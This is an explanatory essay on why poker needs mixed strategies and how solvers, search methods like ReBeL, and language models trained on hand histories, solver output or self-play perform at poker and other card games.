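A small betting game shows why poker can require randomness. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, solves it for any size of pot and bet. Suppose the pot is 1 and the only possible bet is 0.5. The bettor is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and knows which. The caller's hand beats the losing hand and loses to the winning one. If the bettor checks, the higher hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can call or fold. The table shows what the bettor receives, leaving out money already in the pot.

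| Bettor's hand | Check | Bet, and the caller folds | Bet, and the caller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Losing | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The bettor should always bet a winning hand, because a call can only increase the winnings. The remaining decisions are how often the bettor should bluff with a losing hand and how often the opponent should call.

No fixed choice is stable. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller should always call. But then the bettor should stop bluffing, so the caller should always fold, and the bettor should start bluffing again. At equilibrium, each player makes the other indifferent between their two actions.

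If the caller calls with probability *c*, a bluff earns

(1 − *c*) × 1 − *c* × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5*c*.

Checking a losing hand earns 0, so bluffing and checking earn the same when *c* = 2/3. If the caller called less often, the bettor would profit by bluffing with every losing hand.

For the caller, the decision depends on the bettor's range. If a fraction *p* of bets are bluffs, a call earns

1.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 0.5,

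while folding earns 0. The two are equal when *p* = 1/4, or one bluff for every three winning hands. Since winning and losing hands are equally common, the bettor must bluff with 1/3 of the losing hands.

The bettor earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 2/3 of the pot at equilibrium, all of it from winning hands. Losing hands earn nothing on average whether the bettor bluffs or checks, but the caller calls bets from winning hands only because some bets are bluffs.

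### Copying the most frequent action

Suppose a model has learned these probabilities perfectly from an expert's games, but always plays the most frequent action. Because the expert checks 2/3 of losing hands and calls 2/3 of bets, the model never bluffs and always calls. It would still get a perfect score on a test that measured only how often it chose the expert's most common action in each situation.

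| Bettor's average earnings when | The copy's opponent plays the equilibrium | The copy's opponent has adapted |
|---|---|---|
| The copy bets | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| The copy calls | 2/3 | 3/4 |

A caller who has adapted to the copy folds to every bet, so the copy wins only the original pot, and only with its winning hands. A bettor who has adapted never bluffs and collects an extra half a pot with every winning hand. The copy loses 1/6 of a pot per hand as bettor and 1/12 as caller, an average of 1/8.

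The copy loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent, whose calls make bluffing and checking equally good. A bettor who never bluffs still earns 2/3, so the match result will not reveal the fault, however long the match lasts. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) prove the general rule in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*. A player who uses only actions that the equilibrium policy sometimes plays can keep just the most frequent of them without changing the average result against an equilibrium opponent.

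*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is choosing an equilibrium action too often or too seldom. The benchmark has language models play against a near-equilibrium program that does not adapt, and measures only expected-value mistakes. The paper also examines the models' choices directly and finds that they mix their actions too little.

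A poker program can do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) estimated the exploitability of several programs, including the second- and third-place programs in that year's computer poker competition. All of them were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. Programs that treated similar cards as identical lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to the opponent that exploited them most.

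But an equilibrium policy does not earn the most against weak players. If the caller in the example always folds, the equilibrium bettor still earns 2/3, while a bettor who bluffs every time earns the whole pot. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) also argues that equilibrium play in full poker is safe but gives up money that a player could win by adapting.

### Low temperature and lost bluffs

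In chess, Zhang and colleagues found that sampling at low temperature let a model beat the players it had learned from, because it removed their scattered errors. Low temperature would also change how often the model in the example bluffs and calls. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 become 1/5 and 4/5, so the model bluffs with a fifth of its losing hands and calls four-fifths of bets. An opponent who adapted to this could hold the model to 0.6 of the pot when the model is the bettor, and could take 0.7 of the pot when the model is the caller. Near temperature zero, the model becomes the copy described above.

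Low temperature can remove mixing that a poker player needs, though this is an inference from the theory and not a finding of Zhang and colleagues. It would also remove some real mistakes, such as folding a hand that cannot lose. The net effect depends on what share of the rarer actions in the records are mistakes rather than part of a sound mixture.

Averaging many players could even help at temperature 1. Suppose a third of the players in the records always bluff with losing hands and the others never do. Each player is exploitable, but a model that samples from their average bluffs with a third of its losing hands. Lowering the temperature would undo this advantage.

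Ganzfried and colleagues tested something close to zero temperature on real poker programs, which played full Texas hold'em using the solution to a simplified version of the game. Their method, *purification*, keeps only the most probable action in each situation. They measured its effect on two programs for limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

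| Program | Original policy | Actions below 15% removed | Only the most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | 235 | 259 | 437 |
| GS6 | 464 | 318 | 350 |

Purification made Hyperborean much easier to exploit, as the betting example would predict, but it improved GS6. The researchers suggest that GS6 had solved a cruder simplification of the game, so many of its small probabilities were errors. A purified program for no-limit hold'em also won a division of the 2010 computer poker competition. It had little reason to mix, because 15 of the 17 entries with published descriptions played a fixed policy that didn't adapt to opponents. Removing rare actions may therefore help a language model whose probabilities are poor and whose opponents don't adapt, but hurt one that has learned good probabilities.

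Poker also doesn't require a random choice in every situation. If the bettor in the example held a winning hand at least 3/4 of the time, they could always bet and the caller could always fold. The hands can also supply the randomness. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* describes a game in which neither player needs to choose at random. Each player receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. With a bet equal to the pot, the bettor should bet with any number above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with the rest. The caller should call with any number above 5/9.

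The bluffs in that game come from the worst hands, since a middling hand can still win after a check. A model that always played the most frequent action could copy this policy without loss if it told the hands apart accurately. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible pairs of hole cards, so a player can get some of the necessary variety from the cards but needs random choices for the rest. In both games, bluffs have to make up the right proportion of bets across all the hands a player could hold.

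### How a solver finds the right proportions

A *solver* is a program that computes an approximate equilibrium. Many use *counterfactual regret minimization*, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced. It applies regret matching separately at every information set in the game. SearchBot used regret matching to choose orders for a single turn of Diplomacy.

The solver plays both sides. For action *a* at information set *I*, the running total of regret is

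R(*I*, *a*) = Σ π₋ᵢ(*I*) × [*u*(*I*, *a*) − *u*(*I*)],

where the sum runs over the rounds so far. Here *u*(*I*, *a*) is the player's average result after taking *a* at *I*, and *u*(*I*) is the average result of following the current policy there. The weight π₋ᵢ(*I*) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to *I* if the player tried to get there. This is the counterfactual part. It lets the solver keep learning about situations that the player's own policy has begun to avoid. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

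In the betting example, suppose the bettor always bets winning hands. In the first round, the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands and the caller calls half of the bets. Bluffing then earns 0.25 on average and checking earns 0, so the bettor always bluffs in the second round. Calling also does better than folding, so the caller always calls. Each bluff now loses 0.5, so the bettor bluffs with only 1/4 of losing hands in the third round and none in the fourth, which eventually leads the caller to fold more. Both policies keep changing in response to each other, but their averages over all rounds approach bluffing with 1/3 of losing hands and calling 2/3 of bets.

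Zinkevich and colleagues prove that minimizing regret leads toward an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game in which players remember their own past actions and observations. If each player's average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average policy to another. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

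An early solver using counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) grouped similar cards to reduce two-player limit hold'em from about 9 × 10¹⁷ states to 1.65 × 10¹². After two billion training rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, an opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, though an opponent in the full game might have won more. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the program Cepheus reached an exploitability below one thousandth of a big blind per game.

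Researchers can check results more precisely in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and 936 information sets. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) ran the method on this game for a million rounds and brought exploitability below 0.000001.

A solver learns from the rules of the game, without records of human play. Its policy assigns a probability to every action in every information set. A hand history shows only the action a player took at each decision, so a model that learns from these records needs many similar hands to estimate such probabilities.

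### Why search from the current position fails

Search added almost 300 rating points to Schultz and colleagues' chess model. The search relied on each position having a value that does not depend on how the players reached it. With hidden cards, the same shared cards and bets can have different values, because the range of hands they imply differs from player to player.

An action's value can depend on how often the player chooses it. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller learns to fold and a single bluff earns 1. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller learns to call and a bluff loses 0.5. At equilibrium a bluff earns 0, the same as checking, so a search that compared only these two values could not find the correct proportion of 1/3. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, identify this as the reason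 methods such as AlphaZero's are unsound in poker.

Search can go wrong even when it knows the correct ranges. Suppose the caller faces a bet and knows that exactly 1/4 of bets are bluffs. Calling and folding both earn 0, so a search may choose to fold every time. A bettor who learns this can bluff with every losing hand and win the whole pot instead of 2/3 of it. A tiny error in the estimated range would also be enough to make the search always call or always fold. Researchers call this kind of search *unsafe* because it treats the earlier play as fixed when an opponent could change it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that unsafe search can produce an exploitable policy even when the earlier play was optimal.

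The best policy can also depend on parts of the game that the players can no longer reach. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows this with a coin that only the first player sees. That player can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise the second player guesses the side, and the first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. The second player should guess heads 25 per cent of the time. If the two sale payoffs are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same. The sale payoffs matter because they determine which coins the first player would rather sell.

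One remedy is to compute a rough policy for the whole game in advance, then improve it during play without giving the opponent new opportunities. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program calculates how much the opponent could earn with it against the old policy. It then looks for a new policy for the current part of the game that doesn't let the opponent earn more with any of those hands. In the betting example, the caller must call at least 2/3 of the time to keep the opponent from earning more than 0 with a losing hand, and at most 2/3 of the time to keep the opponent from earning more than 4/3 with a winning hand. The caller must therefore call exactly 2/3 of the time, which is the correct mixture.

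Brown and Sandholm developed stronger versions of this technique for Libratus, the first program to beat top players at two-player no-limit hold'em. That game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, which is far too many to solve directly, compared with 10¹³ in the limit version.

### ReBeL: search over public beliefs

ReBeL, a program by Brown and colleagues, changes what counts as a position. They explain the idea with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the player's actual card.

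Everyone can now use the rules of probability to update both ranges after each action. The position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card. Nobody has private information now, but the game is strategically the same as the original if the players know each other's policies. Brown and colleagues call this kind of position a *public belief state*. In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does.

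ReBeL learns by playing against itself in a repeated cycle:

1. From the current public belief state, it builds a tree of the next few actions.
2. It runs counterfactual regret minimization on the tree and uses a neural network to estimate the values at the end of each branch. It recalculates these estimates in every round, because a change in policy changes the ranges there.
3. It adds the resulting values for the current state to the network's training data.
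4. It moves to a state at the end of one of the branches and repeats the process until the hand is over.

Against a real opponent, the program doesn't know the other player's policy, so it can't be sure of the ranges. ReBeL runs the same search, stops at a randomly chosen round and assumes that both players follow the policies from that round. Any one of these policies may be poor, but Brown and colleagues prove that, if ReBeL's value estimates are accurate, choosing the round at random makes its play an approximate equilibrium on average.

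ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist in two-player poker, by 16.5 big blinds per 100 hands over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 6.9. It took at most five seconds per decision. Self-play was essential to its training. In a simplified version of hold'em, a network trained on randomly generated ranges, most of which would never arise in play, learned nothing useful.

The method's network input grows with the number of private hands that the players might hold, which is manageable in hold'em but not in games where players share very little public information. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum games. A language model reading a hand history has a more basic problem, because the ranges depend on both the public actions and the two players' policies, and the text states only the actions.

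### Simultaneous orders in Diplomacy

Diplomacy also calls for mixed strategies. Suppose that a German army in Burgundy can enter either Paris or Marseille, both empty, and that a single French army in Gascony can move to either one. If both armies choose the same city, they block each other; otherwise, Germany captures a supply centre. When the two centres are equally valuable, each player should choose at random with equal probability, because Germany could take Marseille every time from a French player who always protected Paris.

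An equilibrium strategy can require unequal probabilities. Brown and colleagues describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner scores two points instead of one whenever either player has chosen scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Regret matching can find such proportions.

Once the players reveal their orders, a Diplomacy program can begin its next search from the map without estimating where any piece might be. In poker, uncertainty about the cards carries over from one betting round to the next, and each bet changes the estimate of which hands each player is likely to hold.

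## Training experiments on poker and other card games

A player who wins 20 chess games in a row is almost certainly stronger than the opposition, but 20 straight winning hands in poker may only reflect good cards, so poker records make it hard to tell which decisions are worth copying. Some researchers have trained language models on the records of players with good results, while others have used solvers or self-play.

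### Human hand histories

Huang and colleagues drew PokerGPT's training data from logs of more than a million PokerStars hands. They dropped the hands that ended without a showdown, then selected the players with the highest win rates, excluding those with few hands. This left about 120,000 hands. Each example describes the table in text. It also names the player's best combination so far, such as a pair or a flush, because a language model may not recognise it from the cards.

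They trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Facebook, in three steps:

1. The model learned to predict the recorded player's action.
2. A second model, the reward model, learned to score actions, using the win rates of the players who took them. The worst players supplied bad examples.
3. In reinforcement learning, the first model proposed actions and learned to prefer those that the reward model scored highly.

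All three steps took 9.5 hours on one consumer graphics card.

PokerGPT's weak point is its use of win rates to measure skill. In one comparison, the best group of players had won more than 150 big blinds per 100 hands. Zhuang and colleagues describe 5 to 9 as exceptional, so most of that group's success must have come from luck or from the way the researchers selected hands. PokerGPT's reward therefore depends partly on how lucky the player had been, whereas the reward Hwang and colleagues used to train models on chess puzzles depended on the move itself.

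Huang and colleagues report that PokerGPT beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, by 15.8 bb/100 over 10,000 hands. They rank it above ReBeL, which won 4.5 bb/100 against the same opponent. But a program that wins more from one opponent isn't necessarily stronger, since an equilibrium policy does not try to exploit mistakes.

The reported spread of 4.9 bb/100 is also surprisingly small. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes a program, not a language model, that played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, and its result had a margin of 3.7 bb/100. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of hands, so 10,000 hands should give a margin of about 35 bb/100. PokerGPT played cautiously, and cautious players have steadier results, but that probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference. If the margin was near 35 bb/100, PokerGPT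 may have had no advantage.

A further experiment makes the result harder to accept. Huang and colleagues trained versions of the model, each on 50,000 hands from players in a different range of win rates, and tested them against Slumbot.

| Win rate of the recorded players, bb/100 | Model's result against Slumbot, bb/100 |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 122 |
| 60 to 120 | 103 |
| 0 to 50 | 61 |
| Below 0 | −57 |

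The best version beat Slumbot by almost eight times the margin in the main result. Slumbot would have lost less by folding every hand, which loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands. A fault in the test seems more likely than a real win of that size.

The four versions rank in the order one would expect from the chess results, because a model trained to imitate play usually reflects the quality of its data. The differences between them are far larger than any found with CHSM8, the chess model whose rating barely changed after training on grandmasters' games. However, PokerGPT's scores are too doubtful to be good evidence on either point.

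PokerGPT also played 1,000 hands at each table size from 2 to 15 players. It made a profit at every size, though a smaller one as the number of players increased. All its opponents followed a fixed rule based on their chance of winning the hand, so the test does not show how it would do against players who adapt.

### Solver output

A solver calculates its policy rather than deriving it from results, so luck doesn't affect the labels it provides. Zhuang and colleagues used solver policies for six-player hold'em to build PokerBench, which has 560,000 training situations and 11,000 test situations. They treated the solver's action as the correct answer and kept only situations in which the solver takes one action more than half the time.

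This makes answers easy to grade, but it reduces a mixed strategy to a single action. A model that learned this data perfectly would play like the copy in the betting example, which never bluffs and always calls. A high score on PokerBench is evidence that a model can find the main action, but not that it mixes actions correctly.

Zhuang and colleagues also made folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising equally common in the test. Otherwise, a model could have scored close to 90 per cent by always folding.

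Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on 110,000 of the training situations, gave the exact answer, including the size of any bet, 78.26 per cent of the time. GPT-4, with five worked examples in its prompt but no special training, scored 53.55 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues found something similar in chess, where a fairly small model learned a great deal from a strong program.

Zhuang and colleagues also saved the model at three points in training, when it scored 59, 66 and 78 per cent, and had these versions play 50,000 hands against one another. The best version beat the middle one by 24.8 bb/100 and the weakest by 50.9 bb/100. So versions with higher scores played better, at least within one model.

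Against GPT-4, however, the best version lost by 22.2 bb/100. The match lasted only 1,000 hands because GPT-4 was expensive to run, so the total loss was 222 big blinds, just over two full stacks. By the same scaling as before, 1,000 hands would leave a margin of error of about 110 bb/100. Players started each hand with 100 big blinds, half as many as against Slumbot, which reduces the effect of luck, but the match was still far too short to show which model was better.

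GPT-4 made a *donk bet*, which means betting first into an opponent who led the betting before the flop, in 15 of the 60 hands where it had the chance, and won all 15. Solvers rarely make this bet because that opponent usually has the stronger range of hands, so it hardly appears in the training data. On the flop and turn, GPT-4 bet or raised an average of 0.82 times per round, compared with 0.31 for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model also folded more often than a solver would.

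GPT-4 was also easy to exploit. Before the flop, it re-raised only with its best hands, so an opponent who noticed could have folded to those re-raises and lost little. The fine-tuned model had not been trained to detect this pattern, because the solver's policies are based on the assumption that both players are at equilibrium.

DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy program, had also played badly against opponents with unfamiliar habits, but it struggled with conventions for cooperating, which two poker players do not need. An exact equilibrium policy can't lose on average in two-player poker, so unless the fine-tuned model lost through bad luck, it must have copied the policy imperfectly. Ruoss and colleagues had reduced this problem in chess by taking training positions from human games, so their model learned what to do after bad moves.

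Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, used both human and solver data. They cite the success of language models in chess and Diplomacy as their motivation. They criticise PokerGPT for learning from low-stakes games in which many cards are unknown and many players are weak. Their human data came from Maugin, who had played professionally, and contained 320,000 decisions from 8,800 games of Spin & Go, a short three-player tournament.

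After fine-tuning on these records, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced Maugin's exact action 80 per cent of the time. No model could score 100 per cent, because a professional may raise with a given hand 70 per cent of the time and call with it the rest of the time. About 1.4 per cent of the model's actions were illegal, but most of these were easy to correct, such as a "raise" when nobody had bet.

In the second stage, Maugin and Cazenave added 270,000 hands from a solver. They kept 50,000 examples from the human data so that the model would not forget what it had learned. Training made the solver's action more likely relative to the alternatives. Maugin and Cazenave call this reinforcement learning, but the model earned no rewards for its own play, so it was closer to imitation. The final model agreed with the solver in 78 per cent of test decisions, counting bets within half a big blind of each other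 as the same.

They treated the action with the highest expected value as correct. This causes a problem in poker because the actions in an equilibrium mixture have the same expected value, so tiny errors in the solver's calculation may determine which one ranks highest. A model that learns to prefer that action does not learn the mixture. In chess, always choosing the same one of two equally good moves usually does no harm.

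The version trained only on Maugin's games at first lost heavily to Slumbot because it kept betting all its chips. This is often correct with the 25 big blinds or fewer that players have in Spin & Go, but disastrous with the 200 they have against Slumbot. After Maugin and Cazenave replaced these bets with smaller ones, the model won 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 26.3. It probably had an advantage, but the size is very uncertain. Slumbot does no search during play, so it is a limited test of whether an opponent could exploit the model.

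This result does not apply to the final model, which never played Slumbot. But the final model beat the earlier version by 13.2 ± 7.2 bb/100 over 10,000 hands, in which the players swapped cards to reduce the effect of luck.

SpinGPT's all-in bets resemble the failure of C1-4B, the language model that learned chess from puzzles and then lost every full game. SpinGPT's improvement in the second stage resembles that of SearchBot in Diplomacy, which started from a policy trained on human play and became much stronger by calculating equilibria.

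### Written reasoning and calls to a solver

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, studied the reasoning that models write before they act. They found three common faults:

- Models relied on rules of thumb instead of comparing ranges and odds.
- They got facts wrong. GPT-4o called the king of spades and ten of clubs a weak hand, although its chance of winning was about 60 per cent.
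- They acted against their own reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B explained why it should fold a three and a ten, and then raised.

The last fault also appeared in chess, where a model's written argument often did not support its move.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini grade the reasoning for each fault from 0 to 2, where 2 is best. These grades are only a rough guide. They checked the grader on 20 examples of "professional" reasoning that they had generated with GPT-5 rather than collected from professional players.

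They first tried to correct the faults by training Qwen2.5-7B. A solver chose actions, and GPT-5-mini wrote explanations for them, using odds and ranges that other programs had calculated. The model learned to imitate about 5,000 of these explanations. It then went through reinforcement learning with a reward based on the solver's regret totals:

reward for action *a* = (regret of *a* − average regret) / standard deviation of the regrets.

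GRPO uses a similar formula to compare several answers by their results. Here the solver's numbers replace the result of a single hand, which depends heavily on luck.

The model learned to write like a professional, but its factual accuracy improved only slightly. In Leduc hold'em, poker with a six-card deck, its grade for avoiding rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its grade for factual accuracy rose from 0.86 to 1.06. In one answer, it claimed that the solver would call, although the prompt showed that calling was not legal.

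In chess, Tang and colleagues had more success with a similar method, but they trained their model to imitate almost eight times as many explanations, and a chess position contains every fact the model needs. A poker player has to calculate odds against a range of hidden hands, and an explanation that gives the answer may not teach a model to do the calculation.

Dai and colleagues therefore gave the model a solver to call during play. In this system, ToolPoker, the model sends a query, receives the solver's action along with the odds and ranges, and uses these to complete its reasoning before acting. During training, it earned rewards for choosing the solver's action, following the required format and making queries that worked. The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games against two programs based on counterfactual regret minimization.

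| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em, against CFR+ | Limit hold'em, against DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Explanations and regret rewards | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | −5.0 |

A hundred games is a very small sample, especially in limit hold'em, where a player can lose up to 99 chips in one game. But a result close to a draw makes sense, because when a model relays a solver's actions, the match is effectively between two solvers. ToolPoker's results show that a language model can learn to use a solver reliably, but not that the model itself plays well.

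In both Cicero and ToolPoker, a program separate from the language model chooses the actions, but Cicero's messages could win allies, while ToolPoker's explanations have no effect on its opponent. Calling a solver can also preserve a mixed strategy, if the solver picks actions at random in the right proportions.

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) turns a solver's policy into short, readable rules and gives them to a language model before it works out how often to take each action. The paper argues that neither human examples nor a model's own explanations reliably capture complete mixed strategies.

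### One model for eight card games

Each of the poker models above learned one form of the game. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight games, first separately and then together. Three of the games are long and complex: DouDizhu, in which two "farmers" play against a "landlord"; GuanDan, a Chinese game for two teams of two; and Japanese mahjong, which uses tiles instead of cards. The others are Uno, gin rummy, and the Leduc, limit and no-limit forms of hold'em.

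The mahjong data came from expert players' records, and programs generated the data for the other games. The researchers kept only decisions where the winning side had more than one legal option. They used a million decisions for each of the three complex games and 400,000 for each of the others.

With more training data, the models came to play DouDizhu and GuanDan almost as well as the programs they learned from. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on all eight games won 85 per cent of its DouDizhu games against a rule-based program, up from 9 per cent before training. As in chess, language models can learn to play well by copying a strong program.

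The hold'em results are weaker evidence because the teachers were DQN programs and the opponents played at random. DQN is a reinforcement learning method designed for games without hidden information. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from a DQN program over 100 games of Leduc hold'em but lost 24 to CFR+, which suggests a DQN program is not a very strong teacher. A model can also beat a random player without knowing how to bluff or when to call a bluff.

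Keeping only the winning side's decisions can also leave bad play in the data. When the farmers won at DouDizhu, the researchers kept the moves of both, even if one had played badly. They suspect this is why a 14-billion-parameter model won only 57 per cent of its games as a farmer, compared with 78 per cent for the 7-billion model, although it did better as the landlord. PokerGPT's selection of winning players has a similar weakness.

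Training on one game sometimes helped with another. The table shows Qwen's scores after training on the games in the first column. The DouDizhu scores are shares of games won, and the no-limit scores are average rewards.

| Trained on | DouDizhu | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| None of the games | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| DouDizhu | 0.81 | 2.54 |
| GuanDan | 0.29 | 2.62 |
| Mahjong | 0.02 | −0.87 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.08 | 7.58 |
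| No-limit hold'em | 0.12 | 7.75 |
| All eight games | 0.85 | 4.86 |

Skills transferred best between games with similar rules. Training on Leduc hold'em, with its six cards, was almost as useful for no-limit hold'em as training on no-limit itself. GuanDan helped with DouDizhu, but DouDizhu hardly helped with GuanDan. Training on mahjong made Qwen worse at both games in the table. Similarly, the chess transformer kept its Lichess rating in Chess960 but did badly in Horde, which is much less like ordinary chess.

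Wang and colleagues conclude that DouDizhu and GuanDan conflict with the other six games, because training on all eight usually lowered the scores in those six. But the combined training set also contained fewer examples of most games, with 100,000 decisions from no-limit hold'em instead of 400,000. Llama, one of the models, did better at no-limit after the combined training than after training on no-limit alone. The lower scores could therefore come from conflict between the games, less data, or chance.

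Training on the games lowered the models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues then trained two of the models on 60,000 general examples and 8,000 from the games, which restored part of the lost ability and left most game scores about the same. Researchers can ignore this loss if they are training a model only for chess or poker, but it matters more if the model must also explain its decisions or negotiate.

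### Self-play

A model can learn by self-play without a teacher. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards and a single round of betting. Each player gets one card, and the third stays hidden.

One model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of each game. The two seats in a game can have different average results, so the researchers compared each reward with a running average for that seat:

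advantage = result − average result for this game and seat.

Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve general reasoning, and they contrast this with Cicero's aim of winning a particular game. Their main tests were therefore eight benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science, which do not measure how well a model plays poker. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 34.0 to 43.4 per cent, while imitating a larger model's games of Kuhn poker raised it only to 37.4 per cent.

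In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested playing strength more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The model then improved by 28.7 per cent at Leduc hold'em, which it had not practised. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that skills transfer between similar games. In competitive games, Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested the model against search programs or equilibrium players. As in the betting example, a model can do well against an equilibrium player even if it mixes its actions badly, so it may still be easy to exploit.

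The model also improved by 22.9 per cent at a larger version of Hanabi, but it played that game with copies of itself. Like DORA, it may therefore have learned conventions that a human partner would not know.

Self-play doesn't always help, even in small games. Dai and colleagues also tried it on Qwen2.5-7B after the model had learned to imitate explanations, with rewards based only on game results. In Kuhn poker, the model's average result over 100 games against a range of opponents improved from a loss of 28.8 chips to a gain of 10.7, but in Leduc hold'em, its average loss grew from 47.9 to 72.6 chips. They got better results in both games with rewards based on the solver's regrets, which evaluate each action separately.

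A model trained by self-play may also cycle, learning to beat its current policy, then the new one, until it eventually returns to where it started. *BluffJAX* (2026) calls this a known problem in two-player zero-sum games. It tests several self-play methods on Kuhn and Leduc poker by measuring exploitability.

The choice of training opponents affects which players a model can beat. Liu and colleagues found that training against a fixed opponent failed because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. *ECHO-2* (2026) reports a similar problem in Texas hold'em. After reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model went from losing an average of 1.7 chips against another language model to winning 1.2, but it began losing to three rule-based programs.

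*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes the same effect in programs that learned the card game Exploding Kittens and were not language models. More practice against fixed outside opponents made one program the best against four outsiders, two of them language models, but one of the weakest against other trained programs. In Diplomacy, BRBot also did very well against the players it was trained to face and worse against SearchBots.

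The two language models in that study had no special training for the game, but received the same information as the trained programs and the rules in their instructions. As in chess, making legal moves is much easier than choosing good ones. Gemma-4-31B made only 21 illegal moves out of 135,319. The strongest attack, which passes an opponent's attack back with two extra turns, made up 3.7 per cent of its attacks, 0.6 per cent of Qwen3-30B's and 31.9 per cent of the trained programs'.

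Self-play can work in full no-limit hold'em despite the hidden cards. The program that played 900,000 hands against Slumbot had trained by self-play for four days, with little built-in knowledge of poker, and it played about as well as Slumbot. The language models trained by self-play in these studies had practised only on forms of poker with decks of three or six cards.

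## Matches and benchmarks of general-purpose models at poker

The training text of general-purpose models includes poker books, forum discussions and solver analysis, so the models can explain a bluff without special training. Measuring how well they play is expensive. Luck affects a poker match so much that a reliable result takes thousands of hands, and a single hand can cost 30 cents or more with a leading reasoning model.

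### Taking luck out of the result

In 2015, four professionals played a public match of 80,000 hands against Claudico, one of the top poker programs of the time. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over seven days, a margin that professionals consider huge. Yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, as Burch, Schmid and colleagues point out in *AIVAT* (2016). The later test of Libratus took four professionals 20 days, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

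AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how lucky a player was in each hand and adjusts the result. Whenever chance intervenes, for example when the dealer turns over a card, it adds a correction:

correction = Σ P(*b*) × *u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*)

Here *a* is the card dealt, the sum runs over every card *b* that could have been dealt, and *u* is an estimate of the player's result after each card. A lucky card therefore lowers the score, and an unlucky one raises it.

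Suppose a model and its opponent have each put their last 20 big blinds into the pot with one card to come, and 11 of the 44 unseen cards win the hand for the model. The model wins 20 big blinds a quarter of the time and loses 20 otherwise, an average loss of 10. With exact estimates, the correction subtracts 30 after a winning card and adds 10 after a losing one, so the adjusted result is −10 either way.

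The estimates don't have to be exact. If *u* is 10 after a winning card and 0 after a losing one, the corrections are −7.5 and +2.5. Weighted by the chance of each card, they add up to zero, so the adjusted results, +12.5 and −17.5, still average −10. They also lie closer together than the original +20 and −20. Poor estimates remove less luck, but they favour neither player, and nobody can improve their expected score by playing to suit the method.

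AIVAT makes the same correction for the random choices of any player whose policy is known, such as a program that mixes bluffs and checks. It also averages over all the hands this player could have held, weighting each by how likely the policy was to play it the same way. This is fair because the opponent couldn't see the cards and would have acted the same against any of them.

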